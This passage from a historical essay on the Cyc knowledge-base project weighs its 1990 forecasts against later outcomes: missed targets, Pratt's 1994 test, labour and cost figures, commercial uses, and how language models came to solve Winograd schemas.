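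One was their account of substances. The 1990 book treats gold as the set of all pieces of gold. Sets with different members are different sets, so one extra gold ring would make gold a different substance. And if the only gold left in the universe were in Copeland's teeth, gold would be the same thing as the set of his teeth.

A more damaging case concerns what stays the same as time passes. An assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda in the head. Cyc should conclude that she is dead. Its defaults are that loaded guns normally stay loaded and living people normally stay alive. It could follow the first and conclude that Freda is dead, or follow the second and conclude that she is alive and the gun somehow became unloaded. Each conclusion breaks one default, so counting exceptions doesn't show which is right.

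Guha's solution was to prefer the version with the fewest unexplained changes. Cyc contains the fact that being shot with a loaded gun causes death, which explains Freda's change from alive to dead. If it contains nothing about what would unload the gun, it picks the version in which she dies. But Copeland pointed out that this works only while Cyc lacks the everyday fact that taking the bullets out of a gun unloads it. Once a knowledge enterer adds this fact, Freda's death and the gun's unloading both have a known kind of cause, and Cyc again can't choose between the versions. Cyc could perhaps check whether anyone in the story had removed the bullets, but it also couldn't establish that anyone had fired a loaded gun until it settled whether the gun was still loaded.

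This objection matters to the forecast because the plan was to fix Cyc's failures by adding knowledge, and here a piece of ordinary knowledge causes a failure. Copeland predicted that weak foundations would do little harm while the knowledge base was small, but more as it grew. However, he was criticising published definitions and did not report running Cyc on these cases. Lenat and Guha were also aiming only at the common cases. Few everyday questions depend on whether gold is a set, but the example of guns with removable bullets is harder to dismiss as a philosopher's exception.

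## What happened to the forecasts?

Most of the 1990 forecasts that gave a date were due by the middle of the decade, and Cyc missed nearly all of them. The project left MCC around the end of 1994 and became a company, Cycorp, which kept building Cyc for decades and reached one of the targets late.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Almost ten times the first million assertions | 1995 | About a million in 1995; 15 million by 2015 |
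| On the order of 10⁸ axioms | mid-1990s | About 30 million after forty years |
| Two person-centuries of work | mid-1990s | One by 1995, six by 2002, twenty by 2023 |
| Switch to machine reading | mid-1990s | People still checked every axiom in 2023 |
| Human breadth and depth of knowledge | early 2000s | No published test shows it |
| Cyc on every computer | about 2000 | Contracts with government agencies and some large companies |
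| No shortcut to intelligence | none given | Language models learned much of common sense from text |

### The same million

The reported size of the knowledge base was about the same in 1990 and 1995, but the two totals were counted differently. Lenat and Guha reported over a million assertions at the midpoint, and Lenat's 1995 article gave approximately 10⁶, after a person-century of work. Many of the first million were probably single entries in frames, some of which Cyc had inferred. In 1995 Lenat counted only general axioms that people had written, and mentioned separately that Cyc had inferred and stored millions more.

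According to Finney (2001), in the mailing-list post *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, the group had also cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundancies, shortly before Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited and tried Cyc in 1994. Finney added this to a summary of Pratt's report on the visit. The cut left about half a million rules, so Lenat's 10⁶ may be a generous rounding. The number of concepts had meanwhile grown from 30,000 to about 100,000, which suggests that Cyc did get broader.

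Lenat answered that the exact number of assertions is a "red herring", because one general rule can replace a great many particular ones, as in his example of the thousand occupations. Lenat and Marcus later gave a bigger example, the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Stating pair by pair that these kinds have no members in common would take on the order of a hundred million rules, as many as the whole 1990 target. Cyc instead uses the biologists' classification plus a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other.

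This is a good reason not to measure common sense by counting, but counting was the measure Lenat and Guha had chosen themselves. Without it, the only way to find out how much knowledge Cyc contained was to test it with questions.

### Bread is not a drink

Pratt had come with a long list of everyday questions. Stoffer (2000) reproduces one of them in *CYC: Building HAL*: if Tom is three inches taller than Dick, and Dick is two inches taller than Harry, how much taller is Tom than Harry, and can Tom be taller than himself? Pratt never got to ask his prepared questions, which according to Finney were obviously far beyond what Cyc could manage.

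The knowledge Cyc did have was patchy. It had the fact that bread is food, but lacked the facts that bread isn't a drink and that food and drink are normally different things. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and it had the Earth's atmosphere but not the fact that the sky is blue. It also had the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but nothing connecting hunger to starvation. Eight years later, Pratt told Stanford Magazine for *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) that Cyc knew soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not "that you die without food".

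The gap between food and drink is a problem for the red-herring argument. A general rule replaces thousands of specific ones only if somebody thinks to write it, and ten years into the project nobody had thought to write the one needed here.

It was one short session, and Stoffer reports that Pratt found Cyc impressive as an experiment and concluded that he had expected too much. Cyc did better in a 1998 contest, in which the Pentagon gave about a dozen AI systems 300 pages of unfamiliar data and then asked them complicated questions. By Cycorp's account, Cyc scored more than all the others combined. Finney saw no conflict between the two results. In the contest, each team first entered the relevant facts, and Cyc was good at combining facts it had. Pratt was asking about things nobody had prepared it for, which is closer to what the project had promised. Finney found no sign that Cycorp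 had invited Pratt or any other outsider to repeat his test.

### Two thousand person-years

By early 2002 Cyc had taken 600 person-years and $60 million, according to Stanford Magazine, and held 1.5 million assertions. The labour was already three times what had been planned for the whole project. It passed 900 person-years by 2006, and Lenat and Marcus put it at 2,000 in 2023, ten times the plan. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) puts the number of rules in the tens of millions, and Yuxi Liu's history *Cyc* (2025) gives a figure of about 30 million, at a cost of $200 million.

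These totals imply that the staff produced one assertion for every 48 minutes of work up to 2002, and one about every six minutes afterwards (counting 2,000 hours to the year). Lenat estimated that a single rule takes about 80 minutes to work out, write and test. At that speed, 30 million rules would need some 20,000 person-years, so the staff can't have spent that long on most of the later assertions.

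Better tools explain some of the difference. One helps a knowledge enterer generalise, for instance from "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Another flags new assertions that contradict old ones. Liu suggests that much of the later material was specialist knowledge for particular customers, which is easier to write down than common sense. Davis notes that in 2012 the two million facts in OpenCyc, a free extract from Cyc, were mostly taxonomic, meaning they placed one category under another. Lenat and Marcus nevertheless describe almost all of the full knowledge base as general rules of thumb. Outsiders have had no way to settle this, because Cycorp never released the full version and withdrew OpenCyc in 2017.

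Hiring more staff was one of the fallbacks in 1985, but it would not have put the project back on schedule. When Cycorp later tried larger teams, total output generally fell. Lenat and Marcus attribute this to a loss of coherence and longer chains of reporting.

### The date for reading moves

The switch to machine reading was due in late 1995. Lenat wrote then that the group was "now moving toward the transition point" and that he had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years.

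In 2001 Lenat drew a graph of Cyc's learning for a journalist, showing slow growth through the years of hand entry, up to 2000, and then a sharp rise. He now expected the rise to come from volunteers on the internet rather than from Cyc's reading. He forecast ten million assertions in 2002 and a hundred million by 2007, and thought that by about 2011 Cyc would have absorbed everything people had written. OpenCyc was meant to let the public contribute by talking to the program. Cyc did get an online game in which players judged whether its statements were true, but the rapid growth Lenat expected never happened.

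In 2006, members of the Cyc team wrote that the project had originally been a series of ten-year efforts, first building the knowledge base, then language, then automated discovery, and that each would take two to ten person-centuries. This account is hard to reconcile with the midterm report, in which reading was to begin within the first decade.

The same year, the team reported an experiment in which Cyc gathered candidate facts from the web. Human reviewers judged about half of the sentences correct. If a person has to check every sentence and discard half, reading saves some typing but is far from replacing the staff. By 2015 Lenat was saying that Cyc had 95 percent of the knowledge it needed to start reading.

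Eight years later, people were still checking each axiom by hand before it went into Cyc. Lenat and Marcus admitted that Cyc's grasp of English was often not good enough, and certainly worse than ChatGPT's, so they proposed using a language model to interpret English for it. They had asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about whether the listener had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day in 2022. The result looked right at first glance, but it said that the date touched the object, and it omitted the listener. They still thought that repairing garbled CycL might be easier for Cyc than starting from plain English.

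By then Cyc had passed ten million assertions, the level at which Lenat and Guha had expected reading to take over, but this did not happen. The programs that did learn to read had no hand-written store of common sense, which weakens the possible defense that the true threshold is higher.

### Who used Cyc?

Lenat and Guha wrote in 1989 that by about 2000 nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc on it. In 2002 Lenat still told Stanford Magazine that Cyc would underlie almost all the applications people run. His actual business was modest but lasting, with customers that included the Defense Department, drug companies and banks.

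One of the better-documented uses of Cyc was at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, where it helped to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request for patients who had bacteria after a pericardial window (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart), and the system was meant to return a list with the reasons for choosing each one. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes this work as a new company, Lucid, was beginning to sell Cyc more widely. Lenat explained the timing by the "doneness of Cyc". He said that most of what remained to be added belonged to special fields such as finance or cancer medicine. This was a much weaker sense of "done" than in 1990, when the plan was to end the project because Cyc could go on learning by itself.

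Lenat said in a 2019 talk that the clinic's system had needed about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95 percent of the assertions it used to answer questions had already been in Cyc. The 1985 plan had promised reuse on that scale, and this is the most favourable figure in the project's later record. But it comes from the seller, and it doesn't show whether a system built only for heart surgery would have done as well for less. Liu argues that ordinary expert systems and database software also do everything Cyc is known to have done commercially. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Cycorp's speaker more or less agreed, and called the firm "the last surviving large expert system company".

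Researchers mostly stayed away from Cyc. Davis and Gary Marcus wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it, and that they couldn't tell how much of it concerned common sense and how much concerned matters like medical records. A year later Davis observed that only a few people outside the company used it, and that the field as a whole regarded it as "a very elaborate failure". He was less sure that it had failed, since customers had been paying for thirty years and were presumably getting something. He suggested demonstrating Cyc by having it catch impossible readings of a text, such as absurd output from a translation program, a task that ought to have suited it. Liu, writing after Lenat's death in 2023, found no results for Cyc on any public benchmark.

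The American military's research agency, DARPA, had funded some of the work. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written for the agency, Gunning (2018) calls Cyc impressive but concludes that it had not become "a generally useful commonsense service". He mainly blames brittleness, the fault that Cyc was supposed to cure. Its concepts were black or white and never quite matched human ones, people's questions never quite matched its concepts, and every application needed its own adjustments. Gunning was arguing for a new programme based largely on learning, so he had a reason to stress the faults of logic. However, he was nearly as critical of systems that gathered facts from the web, and he considered machine common sense unsolved.

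### Who feared violence?

Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics do not resolve the "they" in his two sentences about police and demonstrators. He meant counts of how often words occur together, as another example in the same article shows. Someone types that Huck liked to rest his bare toes on the "warm rough wooden sock". The writer must have meant "dock", but a program that counts word pairs will favour "sock" because it often occurs with "toes".

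Sentences like the police pair later became a standard test. Hector Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012, naming it after Terry Winograd, who had used a very similar pair in the early 1970s. Each item has two versions that differ by a word or two, and the change switches what the pronoun refers to. The three researchers chose the items so that counting how often words appear together would not help. In the first public contest, in 2016, the best program got 58 percent right, not far above guessing.

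Language models got through it by another kind of statistics. A model of this sort is a network with a very large number of adjustable values. In training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure then shifts the values so that the word that really came next becomes more probable. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google used such models on the challenge by replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn. For Lenat's first sentence, that means comparing

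P("feared violence" | "The police arrested the demonstrators because the police")

with

P("feared violence" | "The police arrested the demonstrators because the demonstrators")

where P(a | b) is the probability of the words a after the words b. The candidate with the higher value is the answer. This got 64 percent right. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71 percent in 2019 and GPT-3 reached 88 percent in 2020, without any training on the task, while models with extra practice on similar sentences passed 90 percent. Today's chatbots answer such questions when a user simply asks.

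Unlike a count of word pairs, the model uses all the preceding text. After "warm rough wooden", "dock" is likelier than "sock", no matter how often the sentence mentions toes. Although writers leave common sense unstated, what they write depends on it. Hardly anyone writes that the dead stay dead, but characters who die in one chapter seldom speak in the next, and a model that has learned this pattern will predict the text better.

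Cycorp's staff were writing down the same kind of knowledge by hand. Lenat and Marcus describe taking a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asking how a reader knows whose head it is. This led them to write down that horses have heads and barns don't, that animals in general have heads, that each has only one, that two horses don't share one, and that a horse keeps the same head all its life. Each of these facts is true and reusable. But a great many pronouns would need this treatment, and the language models didn't require anyone to write such facts down.

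Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote a paper conceding that the challenge had been defeated, but they did not think this settled whether choosing the right pronoun shows common sense. A program can get the right answer from regularities in the wording that a person would never use. Lenat's narrower claim, that statistics could not resolve these sentences, was wrong. His claim that a capable program needs an enormous amount of knowledge has held up better, because the models became good at resolving the sentences only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

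### What is left for hand-written knowledge?

In 2023, Lenat and Marcus argued that explicit knowledge would make AI more trustworthy. Some of their evidence soon became outdated because it relied on the failings of that year's chatbots. For example, ChatGPT had answered that Romeo kills himself, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. Their more lasting point is that Cyc can show every step behind an answer and the source of each fact, whereas a language model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

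They wanted to combine the two kinds of system. Cyc could check a model's statements or generate billions of commonsense truths for models to train on. It could also help train a model to write CycL. Cyc can already turn its assertions into stilted English, so the model could translate that English back into CycL, and Cyc could correct the result against the original.

Lenat and Marcus's most concrete case came from a genetics project with the Cleveland Clinic. The researchers had statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, but many of these were noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, for example from a mutation through a nearby gene, a protein and some ten further steps to early bone loss. Such a chain usually predicts something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could look up in the patients' records. Lenat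 and Marcus don't say how often the predictions held. An argument for explicit rules in expert biology also gives little support to the belief that someone must write down everyday facts, such as that horses have heads.

A more recent proposal is more modest than Cyc was. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop of over 50 researchers who want a public library of checked knowledge. Engineers could install modules from it as easily as software, and each item would come with its source and the conditions under which it holds. The library is meant for uses where people need to inspect the rules, such as calculating income tax, planning a robot's actions and spotting false claims. The proposal doesn't depend on the library existing before a machine can learn to read, and they think language models might help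 write it.

Lenat ended his 1995 article by asking how far a user would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked everyday common sense. Chaudhri and colleagues quote this question and consider it still open, but they list translation, speech recognition and grammar checking among the jobs once meant for Cyc in which AI has since made great progress, all without Cyc. They blame Cyc's restricted licence for its failure to attract a community, and they would judge a successor by whether it improves performance on a set of tasks and whether people other than its makers adopt it.
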